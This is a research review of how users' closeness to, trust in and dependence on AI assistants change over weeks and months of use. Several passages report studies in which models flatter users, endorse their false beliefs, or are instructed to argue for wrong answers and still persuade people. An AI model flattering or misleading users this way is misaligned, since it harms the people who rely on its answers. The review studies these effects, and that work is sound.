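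The engagingness ratings show how large the error could be. A developer who asked people after session 1 would find that warmth raised ratings by 11 points, but one who asked after session 20 would find a gain of about 4. If a warmer manner had a drawback, such as longer or less accurate replies, a developer might accept that drawback for 11 points but not for 4.

The trial shows that first impressions exaggerate the appeal of warmth. However, warm models were still ahead on the last day, so ratings collected after a month would also have favoured them over cold models, though less strongly.

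*PRISM-X* (2026) provides some direct evidence that training can reinforce itself in this way. Researchers trained models on people's preferences, which increased both sycophancy and relationship-seeking, and the people who then judged the models rewarded both again. If a company used those new judgements for the next round of training, the model would presumably become warmer still, at least until people began to recoil from it.

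But human feedback doesn't always reward the same behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines several large datasets recording which AI replies people preferred. In Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, people often favoured replies that endorsed what the user had said, but in Community Alignment they often marked such replies down. Preferences also depended heavily on whether the user was right, since agreeing with a correct statement is a good answer. These data concern agreement, not warmth, but they suggest that a developer's choice of judges and questions matters, as well as how long someone has used the AI.

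Collecting feedback later would not necessarily solve the problem. If people can keep wanting to use a model while liking it less, a company that trained its model to bring users back each week would reward whatever keeps them wanting it, including sadness at the thought of stopping. The company would need to ask regular users how much they still enjoy the conversations and what they get out of them. In the British trial, ratings of helpfulness hardly depended on warmth, so a developer guided by those ratings alone would have had little reason to make the model friendlier.

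## Why do some studies find growing closeness and others decline?

In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood by an AI over four weeks, while people in a three-week American trial felt more understood. Older studies also conflict. Croes and Antheunis's participants felt less close to Mitsuku within seven chats, but most of Skjuve's Replika users described relationships that grew. The studies differed in length, software, topics and questions, and some probably missed the people who liked the agent least.

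### Two trials that found growth

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had its own topic, such as what makes a relationship healthy or how to set boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the model. One kept nothing from day to day, one received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's values, habits and recent life. The results cover the 992 people who finished.

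After each conversation, people described their relationship with the AI by choosing one of seven pictures, which showed the two parties as circles that overlapped to different degrees. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, from about 3.9 on the first day to 4.5 on the fifth. People also came to see the AI as more competent and useful, found the conversations deeper and said they were more likely to act on its advice. Their ratings of how appropriate its behaviour was didn't change, so they weren't just scoring everything higher as the week went on.

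Closeness rose about equally fast with all three versions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated contact produced the growth, but they had no comparison group that skipped the conversations or repeated the same topic. Some of the growth could have come from the topics, for example if the later ones were more personal. The advice question measured what people intended to do, not their actual reliance.

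In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues report a longer trial with 1,364 American adults. They assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, or to no AI. The flattering version was instructed to support the user's views. The neutral version wrote a reply and then removed any validating language. The challenging version pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

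People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Although the AI remembered nothing between conversations, people with the flattering and neutral versions felt slightly more understood over time, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering version. All the other ratings people gave after each conversation, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly.

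Users of the flattering AI were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives (a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group). Ibrahim and colleagues think that comparing people with the AI made human company seem less satisfying. Both groups used an AI, so the result concerns flattery specifically, and the researchers had planned satisfaction only as an exploratory measure.

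| Study | Contact | Agent | What people reported | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croes and Antheunis | 7 chats in 3 weeks | Mitsuku, which used written patterns | Liking, intimacy, empathy | Fell |
| Skjuve and colleagues | 12 weeks of ordinary use | Replika | Their relationship, in interviews | Mostly grew |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 conversations in 5 days | Language model | Closeness, competence, usefulness | Rose |
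| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | GPT-4o | Feeling understood | Rose with flattering and neutral AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 conversations in 4 weeks | Llama-3.1-70B | Feeling understood and connected | Fell |

### Days, weeks and the ability of the agent

Akbulut and colleagues may have stopped too early to see a decline, if people warm to an agent for a few days and then cool. But a study's length in days is a poor measure of how much contact people had. Their participants talked to the AI for 75 to 100 minutes in total, which people in the British trial reached only after two or three weeks. The trials that ran for three weeks also had conflicting results, as people cooled towards Mitsuku but felt better understood by GPT-4o.

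A study's length can still change its result when ratings don't rise or fall steadily. Hwang and colleagues would have reported a decline if they had stopped after the second week, when ratings of their chatbot dipped. None of these researchers randomly assigned people to short or long use, so the idea that closeness first rises and then falls remains a guess.

Differences in the agents' ability are a more promising explanation for the contrast with Mitsuku, which bored people once they could predict its replies. Bickmore's experiments with exercise coaches partly support this, because people kept using a coach with more varied dialogue, but varied dialogue is only one kind of ability. To isolate the effect of ability, researchers would have to give some people a weak model and others a strong one with the same manner for several weeks, which none of these trials did.

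The other evidence on ability is correlational. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), people felt closer to a chatbot after a second session than after the first (2.89 compared with 2.60), and those who thought chatbots more intelligent felt closer to them. Believing that a chatbot is intelligent may make people feel closer to it, but people who already feel close to it may also rate its intelligence more highly.

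Hwang and colleagues found that impressions of a chatbot's ability can change considerably while the underlying model stays the same. After the first conversation, people thought their chatbot about as intelligent as their own AI companion. A week later they rated it 0.81 points lower, and by the fourth week the gap had shrunk to 0.24. Feelings of friendship dipped and recovered at about the same time. Ability also can't easily explain why people felt less understood in the British trial and more understood in the American one, because both trials used fluent language models.

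### Personal topics

The evidence on conversation topic is stronger because researchers have varied the topic in experiments. In the British trial, people who discussed their own lives were more willing to confide than people who debated policy. That gap grew from 4 points out of 100 in the first week to 9 in the fourth, even as the personal conversations became less appealing.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, also assigned people personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Their main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, so the trial provides little direct evidence about closeness.

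Both trials that found growing closeness used only personal topics. This fits the idea that such topics bring people closer to an agent, but neither trial can test it because no participants discussed other topics.

### Flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is the best evidence on flattery. People with the flattering AI felt more understood from the start, and that feeling grew more over time than it did with the neutral AI. But it grew with the neutral AI too, so growth doesn't require flattery.

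The British results make it even harder to explain the disagreement this way. The warmer models in that trial were also more sycophantic, and people's sense of being understood fell faster with them. People may have tired of the warm models' talk about their own feelings and experiences, but not of plain agreement. This is a guess, because neither group of researchers varied warmth and sycophancy separately.

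In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly try all three versions and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering version. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The choices were first impressions, so we can't infer from them which version people would want after a month.

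### Memory and personalisation

An AI's memory of its users did not affect closeness in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues or liking in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. People in the British trial did notice the difference, scoring the AI's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. Memory also moved their view of the AI closer to "friend", but only by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

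An AI's memory of its users may affect their behaviour more than their feelings. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count the opinions, experiences, feelings and personal facts that people revealed. The count rose over the week in every group, but faster among people whose AI remembered them. These people didn't rate their conversations as any deeper than the others did, so they may have been sharing more without noticing. The researchers treat this result as exploratory.

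The same trial shows how easily researchers can mistake something else for an effect of memory. After the first conversation, people with the memory version were less willing to act on its advice than people with the ordinary version. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so the two differed only in their instructions, which told the memory version how to tailor its replies. Those instructions probably made people less willing to follow its advice.

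Memory and personalisation appear to matter more in smaller studies. In *From speaking like a person to being personal*, Araujo and Bol (2023) followed 179 people who used an agent that could personalise conversations. They concluded that the effects depended on the interaction between personalisation and repeated contact, whereas the two hardly interacted in their effect on closeness in Akbulut and colleagues' trial. Araujo and Bol used an older agent and studied different responses, including trust, privacy concerns and whether people followed recommendations.

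People can evidently come to feel closer to an AI that forgets them, at least for a few weeks. Memory might matter more after a year, when there is more to remember and forgetting hurts more. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, young adults described relationships with AI that broke down partly because the companion lost track of their shared past.

### What the questions asked

Some of the disagreement arises because not every rating measures closeness. In the British trial, participants rated how understood they felt once a week, on a measure that also covered feeling connected to the AI and believing it was aware of their thoughts and feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people after each conversation whether they felt understood. Someone could feel slightly better understood with each new problem they discuss and still feel less connected to the AI when looking back on the week.

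The overlapping circles also don't distinguish affection from involvement. Ruth might choose circles that overlap more because she has grown fond of her assistant, or because it now plays a larger part in her day.

Ratings can also move in the opposite direction from behaviour. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion agent called PAIR for 14 days. Their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. They used PAIR just as often, but their opening account in each session became about 3.4% shorter every day, or more than a third shorter over the fortnight. They seem to have learned how much they needed to tell PAIR, but a researcher who had only the messages might report that they were losing interest.

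Across the trials, people tend to enjoy an agent less over time but find it just as useful or more so. So differences in what the studies measure explain much of the conflict, though probably not all of it, because the British and American questions about feeling understood overlap a good deal. Researchers could easily test this by giving both sets of questions to the same people.

### The need for company

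Skjuve's participants had chosen to use a companion app, while Croes and Antheunis recruited mostly students and told them to chat. If people grow close to an agent mainly when they want company, this difference alone could explain why closeness grew in Skjuve's study and declined in the other.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to want company, so they compare people who already differ. In the three-week Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more saw the chatbot as more human. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, found that the effects of flattery on their main outcomes were no stronger in people with weaker social networks. The two findings are compatible because how much company people want may not match how many friends they have. Neither finding shows that the desire for company determines whether closeness grows or declines.

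### The people who left

Interviews with committed users can suggest growth even when most people have cooled. Suppose 100 people start using a companion app, and each rates their closeness to it at 50 out of 100. Over six months, 60 of them fall to 40 and quit. The other 40 rise to 60 and stay. A researcher who then interviews current users finds an average of 60 and hears 40 stories of deepening friendship. But the average for everyone who started is lower than it was at the beginning:

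(60 × 40 + 40 × 60) ÷ 100 = 48

This is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain. To check for it, researchers often compare the earliest answers of those who stayed with those of the people who left. Suh and colleagues did this when they surveyed participants a year after Chandra's five-week trial. Of 149 people, 114 answered, and the other 35 had not clearly differed from them in their motives for using AI or their dependence on it. The check is useful, but it would miss the bias in the example above, because the people who quit and the people who stayed had all started at 50.

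The year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues shows how much leaving out people who quit can affect the result. The number of people describing companionship rose from 173 to 217, but this comparison excluded the 108 respondents who had stopped using chatbots. If about half of them had described companionship at the start, as the continuing users did, the total for all 439 respondents would have fallen slightly, from about 229 to 217.

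In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues counted quitters as having no use, no companionship and no disclosure at the second survey. They got similar results when they left the quitters out, but those results concern how companionship relates to well-being and other use, not whether companionship grew on average. They also applied a *Heckman correction*, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results for it. This correction can't recover what the 743 people who never returned felt, and it depends on correctly modelling why people come back.

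Dropout is a much smaller threat to Akbulut and colleagues' result. About 1,000 people finished, and their closeness rose by roughly 0.6 points on average. To cancel that rise, the 108 who left after starting would have had to fall by an average of about 5.5 points. People began near 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a fall that large was impossible. A similar calculation would be useful for any study that reports growth among those who stayed.

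Ibrahim and colleagues lost more people, about 16% of those in the AI groups. They estimated the missing answers by assuming that people who left would have answered like similar people who stayed. This could overstate growth if people left because they had stopped feeling understood. Even a trial without dropout includes only volunteers. Mitchell and colleagues also note that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording them.

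### One person's path and the average

Average closeness can rise in a group even while it falls for many members. Akbulut and colleagues estimated how much closeness changed per session, called the *slope*, and how much that slope varied between people. The average slope was 0.15, with a variance of 0.12. Taking the square root of the variance gives a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 0.35.

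The variation was thus more than twice the average change. If people's slopes follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie between −0.20 and +0.50, and about a third are below zero. So although the trial found growing closeness in every group, it probably included about 300 people who were growing more distant. In the British trial, too, about 41% of people came to like their model less, and the rest came to like it more.

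Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose ten people each rate their closeness to an agent at 30 until some event, such as a bad night when it helped, raises their rating to 60. If this happens to a different person each day, the average rises steadily by 3 points a day for ten days, even though each person's rating jumped all at once. The ChatGPT users who began to confide in it after an illness in the family or a move to a new city may also have changed suddenly.

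We might expect Ruth to feel a little closer to her assistant each week, based on the average slope. Her own ratings over several weeks would predict her closeness better, and events in her life might predict it better still.

### When the agent or the public changes

In a short trial, researchers can keep the software the same, as Ibrahim and colleagues did by using one date-stamped version of GPT-4o throughout. Outside trials, companies keep updating their products, so someone who has used an assistant for a year has often used several models under one name. Kirk and colleagues found that newer models were friendlier than older ones. A person who reports feeling closer to an assistant after a year may therefore be responding to a friendlier model rather than to growing familiarity. This especially complicates long studies, which are otherwise the best way to find out what months of use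 do.

Public opinion can change during a study too. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for a metaphor for how AI works. They surveyed a new group of about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and analysed almost 11,800 metaphors, including a calculator, a genie, a wise old friend and a thief.

To score how human each metaphor made AI seem, they used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in the sentence:

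human-likeness = log(probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

A metaphor for AI counts as human-like if it scores above zero. Comparing AI to a teacher scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". Warmth depends on whether the metaphor is closer in meaning to words for friendly or cold people, and competence on whether it is closer to words for capable or incapable people.

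Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a friend, teacher or assistant, and fewer to a computer or search engine. Because Cheng and colleagues asked different people each month, these figures can't show whether individuals changed their minds as they got to know an agent. A researcher who had followed one group of chatbot users over the same months might have seen the same rise and attributed it to familiarity.

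Familiarity may partly explain the public shift, since many Americans began using chatbots in those months. News coverage and new products could also have caused it. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't establish the cause and recommend following the same people over time.

Even when a study follows the same people, other changes can look like an effect of long use. Suppose a group's ratings of closeness rise from 50 to 60 over a year. If people who first try the assistant at the end of that year rate their closeness at 57 on the first day, then only about 3 of the 10 points can be due to long use. The other 7 probably come from a change in the assistant or in what people generally think of AI. This comparison is rough, because late adopters may be warier than early ones. Researchers could avoid that problem by recruiting everyone at once and randomly choosing half to wait a year before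 starting.

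## Does experience bring trust in an assistant's answers into line with its accuracy?

After six months, a user might paste an assistant's figures into tax returns without checking them. This is sensible if the figures are nearly always right and the rare mistake does little harm, but otherwise it is reckless. We can't tell which from how the user feels about the assistant. Most trials so far have measured closeness, enjoyment or perceived helpfulness, which researchers can measure without knowing whether any answer was correct. To find out whether months of use improve users' judgement, researchers would have to compare the answers users accept with the correct ones.

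### Two rates, not one

A user can accept a wrong answer, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject a right one, which they call under-reliance. Measuring calibration therefore takes two rates:

acceptance rate = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers

rejection rate = wrong answers rejected ÷ all wrong answers

An ideal user would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. How often someone does each is a much better measure of their reliance than how often they agree with the assistant overall. Suppose the assistant gets 90 of 100 tax questions right, and Ruth accepts 90 of its answers but picks the ten she rejects at random. Her acceptance rate matches its accuracy, but she will have accepted about 81 of the 90 right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, so she isn't telling them apart.

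Even the two rates can overstate how well a user judges the AI's answers if the user already knew the correct ones. Researchers can address this by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, as did 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). They can then count how often people who started out wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and how often people who started out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Almost all of the studies tested people with no special expertise in the task, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely examined how reliance develops over time.

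### Why experience should help

The idea that experience corrects trust comes from research on automation such as autopilots and factory controls. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust should match what a system can do. They described a loop in which people rely on a system, see how it performs and adjust their trust, which changes how much they rely on it next time. In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir used the term *learned trust* for trust based on experience or reputation rather than on a person's personality or situation. Part of it exists before first use, and the rest changes as the person uses the system.

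Lee and See also considered how specific trust is. Ruth might rightly trust the assistant to word a letter but not to know the sales-tax rules of a state where she has few clients. Her trust should also change when the assistant does. She would have to learn from experience which tasks to trust it with and when it has changed, which is harder than learning that it is usually right.

Experience can bring trust into line with accuracy only if the user can see how the system performed. A pilot will probably notice an autopilot drifting off course, but a user who asks an assistant for a tax rate can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right.

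### Five conversations, with and without the right answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments with more than 1,000 people. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was always right, always wrong or right half the time over the first four conversations. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

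The third experiment was the hardest test of the AI's influence. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the people who talked with the AI gave up their correct answer.

| The AI's record in the first four conversations | Participants learned the right answers | Participants did not |
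| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the AI's influence. The always-wrong AI persuaded more people than the always-right one, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback and ended on a question participants were unsure about, the two AIs persuaded nearly equal shares of people, 89% and 90%.

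With feedback, people relied far more on the accurate AI, which Jones and colleagues call calibration. But seeing its good record confirmed also led people to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the AI gave a wrong one. Only 33% of them rejected the wrong answer, compared with 62% of those who had talked to an equally accurate AI without learning that it was right. Feedback taught people how accurate the AI usually was, but not how to recognize when it was wrong. Trusting a usually accurate assistant is still a good choice, but a user who learns only its average accuracy will keep accepting its rare errors.

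Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, when participants disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, an AI changed their minds 83% of the time and a human adviser 50%. Almost everyone who talked to the AI (94%) later identified it as an AI, so people can defer to a machine without mistaking it for a person. By the last conversation, an AI with a perfect record changed participants' minds 90% of the time, which was not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems is mostly lost rather than gained. That is broadly right, but the rise was larger, from 74% to 90%, in a comparison that matched how often the AI was arguing for the truth.

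Trust fell more clearly when participants learned about errors. In the first experiment, the AI that was right half the time persuaded 77% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) also reports that trust fell as people worked through 15 examples, but the trend was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the version of the experiment each person was in.

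People's opinions of the AI were sometimes better calibrated than their behaviour. In the second experiment, participants were never told the correct answers, but they still thought the always-wrong AI had made more mistakes than the always-right one. They followed both equally anyway. In the first experiment, people who had learned of all four errors rated the AI's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them took its advice on the last question. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a similar result for 26 people who used an interface that traced an AI's claims to their evidence. They trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A falling trust score is therefore weak evidence that someone has started rejecting more wrong answers.

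Confidence in their own answer gave people some protection against being misled. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when people were 90% confident of their original answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than against it. When people were 50% confident, the difference was only about one point. Ruth mostly asks about rules she doesn't know, so she will usually be closer to the 50% case.

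All this happened in one sitting, and conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute, so the results can't show what happens over months. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right, and few real assistants are wrong every time or instructed to mislead. Over months, Ruth might notice contradictions or hear from an annoyed client. But she is unlikely to learn the right answer immediately after every conversation, so the condition without feedback is probably closer to her daily use.

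### One caught error in forty days

A simple calculation shows how little feedback an ordinary user may get. Suppose Ruth asks ten questions a day, the assistant is right 95% of the time, and she checks one answer in 20, chosen at random. The number of errors she catches each day is:

10 answers × 0.05 wrong × 0.05 checked = 0.025

At that rate, she catches one error every 40 days. In that time she receives 400 answers, of which about 20 are wrong, and she misses 19 of those.

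Errors that Ruth doesn't notice look to her like correct answers. If she judges the assistant by the one error she has noticed in 400 answers, she will put its accuracy at 99.75%. She would get a better estimate by counting only the 20 answers she checked, of which 19 were right. But 20 is a small sample. Even if the assistant is right only 95% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 checked answers will all be right, so she couldn't tell from a perfect record whether its accuracy was 95% or 99%.

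By month 6, Ruth will have had about 1,800 answers and caught four or five errors. Her confidence can grow with every answer in which she notices no error, but her calibration stays the same, because she still accepts every right answer and rejects only one wrong answer in 20. If her growing confidence leads her to check one answer in 40 instead of one in 20, she will catch an error only every 80 days, and the assistant will seem to have improved.

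Real users choose which answers to check. If Ruth checks the ones that look odd, she will catch more errors than she would with random checks for the same effort, and she may learn which subjects the assistant handles badly. This is the most plausible way for long experience to improve calibration. It depends on her knowing enough for a wrong answer to look odd, so it should work better for bookkeeping than for the tax law of an unfamiliar state. She will also learn of some errors without checking, for example when a tax office writes to a client. But the letter may arrive a year later, when she no longer remembers where the figure came from.

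Many people may check fewer than one answer in 20. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a worldwide study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

### What people learn over weeks and months

Programming should be one of the easier areas in which to learn from experience, because wrong code often fails when someone runs it. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes and explains code. The students rated their trust in Copilot before a class on it, at the end of the class and after a ten-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

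Students' trust in Copilot rose on average over the study. But after the project, they stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check or correct its work, and they often gave its wrong suggestions as a reason for trusting it less. So they seem to have become both more confident in the tool and more aware of its limits, which is what Lee and See's loop should produce. But Shah and colleagues measured the students' attitudes, not how many bad suggestions they accepted. The class may also partly explain the early rise in trust, because an instructor demonstrated Copilot's features and used it to complete a project the students had already done by hand.

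The study closest to the question is *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), which followed users of ChatGPT and other tools for about six months. It surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. Ratings of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on an eight-point scale, then stayed about level at 4.9. The share who felt able to check the answer to a difficult problem rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%.

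The surveys also included four mathematical problems, so the researchers could compare confidence with accuracy. The hardest was to maximise profit under several constraints. In the third survey, 93.8% believed ChatGPT's solution to it was right, but only 47.8% of the submitted answers were correct. These percentages seem to describe different groups. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated its solution, and 93.8% matches 15 out of 16, while 47.8% is 11 out of all 23. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have come from people who worked without ChatGPT. The paper's summary gives the gap as 34.6 percentage points, not the 46 that these figures imply.

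The changes over time are also uncertain. Hümmer and colleagues recruited whoever was willing, had no comparison group, and didn't test for statistical significance, and people joined and left between surveys. The results are consistent with the worry that people's confidence in AI can grow while they become less sure they can check its answers, but can't show that months of use caused either change.

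Noticing errors doesn't always reduce trust. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements by a language model. About two thirds of those who used such models had noticed some. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Unchanged trust may already have been well calibrated, since someone who had always expected mistakes had no reason to trust the model less. Some of the loss arose during the survey, because people learned about hallucinations from the example in it.

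Eleven percent of respondents adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted an answer completely when a mistake would be harmless, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. The assistant's accuracy doesn't depend on how much the answer matters, so this isn't strictly calibration. Trusting answers less when more is at stake is still a good rule for deciding what to check, and it probably prevents more harm than checking at random.

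Frequent users tend to trust assistants more, as *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found among university students. Like other one-off surveys, it can't establish that frequent use causes the higher trust.

Following the same people over time can show whether their trust changes, but not whether the answers are accurate enough to justify it. In the study described in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), staff at a state transport department rated their trust in Microsoft's Copilot assistant before they received it, based on what they expected, and again in the eighth week, based on what they had experienced. The difference can show whether Copilot met their expectations, but they could be delighted with it and still miss most of its errors. Diaries have a similar limit. For *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who sought emotional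 support from AI recorded their feelings of trust after conversations over two weeks. These records can reveal what makes trust rise or fall, but advice about a quarrel, for example, seldom has a correct answer to compare it with. Similarly, the people in Akbulut and colleagues' trial who became more willing to take an AI's advice over five days may have been right or wrong to do so.

### Misjudging the time saved

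Unnoticed errors may not be the only obstacle, since people also misjudge things they experience directly, such as how long a task takes. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 2,691 participants on simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or writing a short thank-you message. People predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier tasks, it made people about 10 seconds slower, because typing or pasting the request took longer than doing the task.

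In another of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Working alone was faster, but those who had just used AI were less inclined to agree that it was, so a little experience had made their judgement worse.

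These people had a problem similar to Ruth's. They knew how long the tasks had taken with AI but hadn't seen how long the same tasks would take without it. The experiment covered only one session, so more practice might have corrected the mistake. Yu and colleagues also measured time and effort, not accuracy.

People can misjudge how much AI helps them even after working both with and without it. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete tasks in software projects they knew well, some with AI and some without. The programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, but afterwards they estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. Seeing the outcome therefore isn't always enough for people to judge AI accurately, and they may also need to record it.

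### Does warmth make people accept more answers?

A warm manner could harm calibration by making people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, or by making the answers worse. Some evidence supports each effect, but it comes mostly from separate experiments.

In experiments published in 2016, Ewart de Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an animated character or a person, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust fell more slowly when the adviser was more human-like. This suggests that, over long use, people may take longer to respond to the errors of an assistant with a human manner. But the differences between advisers largely disappeared when the advisers made human-like attempts to repair trust.

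Such features can also make individual answers seem better. In a 2024 study of 2,165 Americans by Michelle Cohn and colleagues, participants judged information from a simulated chatbot to be more accurate when they heard it as well as read it. Having the chatbot call itself "I" instead of "the system" made less difference, raising perceived accuracy in only one of the contexts tested. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, by Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), 60 people who could adjust a chatbot's personality said it seemed more human-like and that they trusted it more. Their control over the chatbot could explain this just as well as its manner could, and the study measured attitudes, not whether people accepted wrong answers.

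Human-like phrasing can improve calibration if it indicates how reliable the answer is. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. Warmth usually carries no such information, since an assistant can be equally friendly whether it is right or wrong.

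The studies of companionship offer little evidence that affection for an assistant increases trust in it, although closeness and trust were correlated among Alexa owners. None of these studies measured how many wrong answers people accepted.

Flattery has a more direct link to reliance. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label what the AI advisers did in each conversation. When an adviser flattered someone in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high, after the researchers adjusted for how the person had opened the conversation. They didn't assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations could explain the link. Flattery also wasn't essential, since the newer model in the fourth experiment was still highly persuasive although it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older model on the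 same questions.

The evidence that warmth can make answers worse is stronger. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to be warmer and more empathetic (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, 2025). The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests of ability barely changed, so a developer could miss the problem. If Ruth mentioned her sister and a tax problem in the same unhappy message, a model trained this way might be more likely to confirm her mistake about the tax.

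Developers may be able to make a model warm without this loss. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone acted on the extra errors. To test whether warmth affects reliance over time, researchers could give people either a warm or a neutral assistant for several months, plant the same number of errors in both, and count how many each group accepts each month.

### The accuracy that people are trying to learn

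Even a user who gets good feedback is learning about a particular model. Another model may respond differently to questions it can't answer reliably, for example by guessing instead of saying that it doesn't have an answer.

How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer affects how far people can rely on its confident answers. This rate differs from its overall error rate, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. Suppose one assistant knows the answers to 70 of 100 hard questions and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest. It gives 88 answers, of which 18, or about one in five, are wrong. Another knows only 50 but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, so it gives 52 answers, of which two are wrong. Someone who learned from the second assistant that a confident answer is nearly always right would rely far too much on the first.

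The model may also change without Ruth choosing to switch, and she would be slow to notice because she catches only one error every 40 days on average. If the assistant's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, she would expect to catch two errors in 40 days instead of one. But even if nothing had changed, she would have about a 26% chance of catching two or more in that time.

If the assistant's accuracy rose to 99%, Ruth's habit of accepting every answer would become much safer without any change in her behaviour. But she would catch an error only about every 200 days, so she would have even less practice at recognising the remaining errors.

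## Does long use lead to dependence?

A person can trust an assistant only as much as its accuracy warrants and still depend on it. If Ruth's assistant were right 99% of the time, she would be sensible to use its tax figures, but after a year she might no longer be able to prepare a return without it. She might also find it hard to get through an evening without telling it about her sister. Researchers have often called both the lost skill and the emotional need "dependence", although a person can have one without the other.

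### What the questionnaires ask

*Emotional dependence* means needing the agent for comfort and feeling distressed without it. *Problematic use* is use that a person can't control and that harms other parts of their life. *Practical dependence* means being unable, or no longer willing, to do a task without the agent's help.

| Kind | A typical questionnaire item, paraphrased | How Ruth might show it |
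| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional dependence | Feeling distressed when separated from the chatbot | She can't settle after a quarrel until she has told the assistant |
| Problematic use | Trying to cut back and failing | She chats past midnight again, despite deciding to stop at ten |
| Practical dependence | Worrying about falling behind on tasks without AI | She puts off a return because the service is down |

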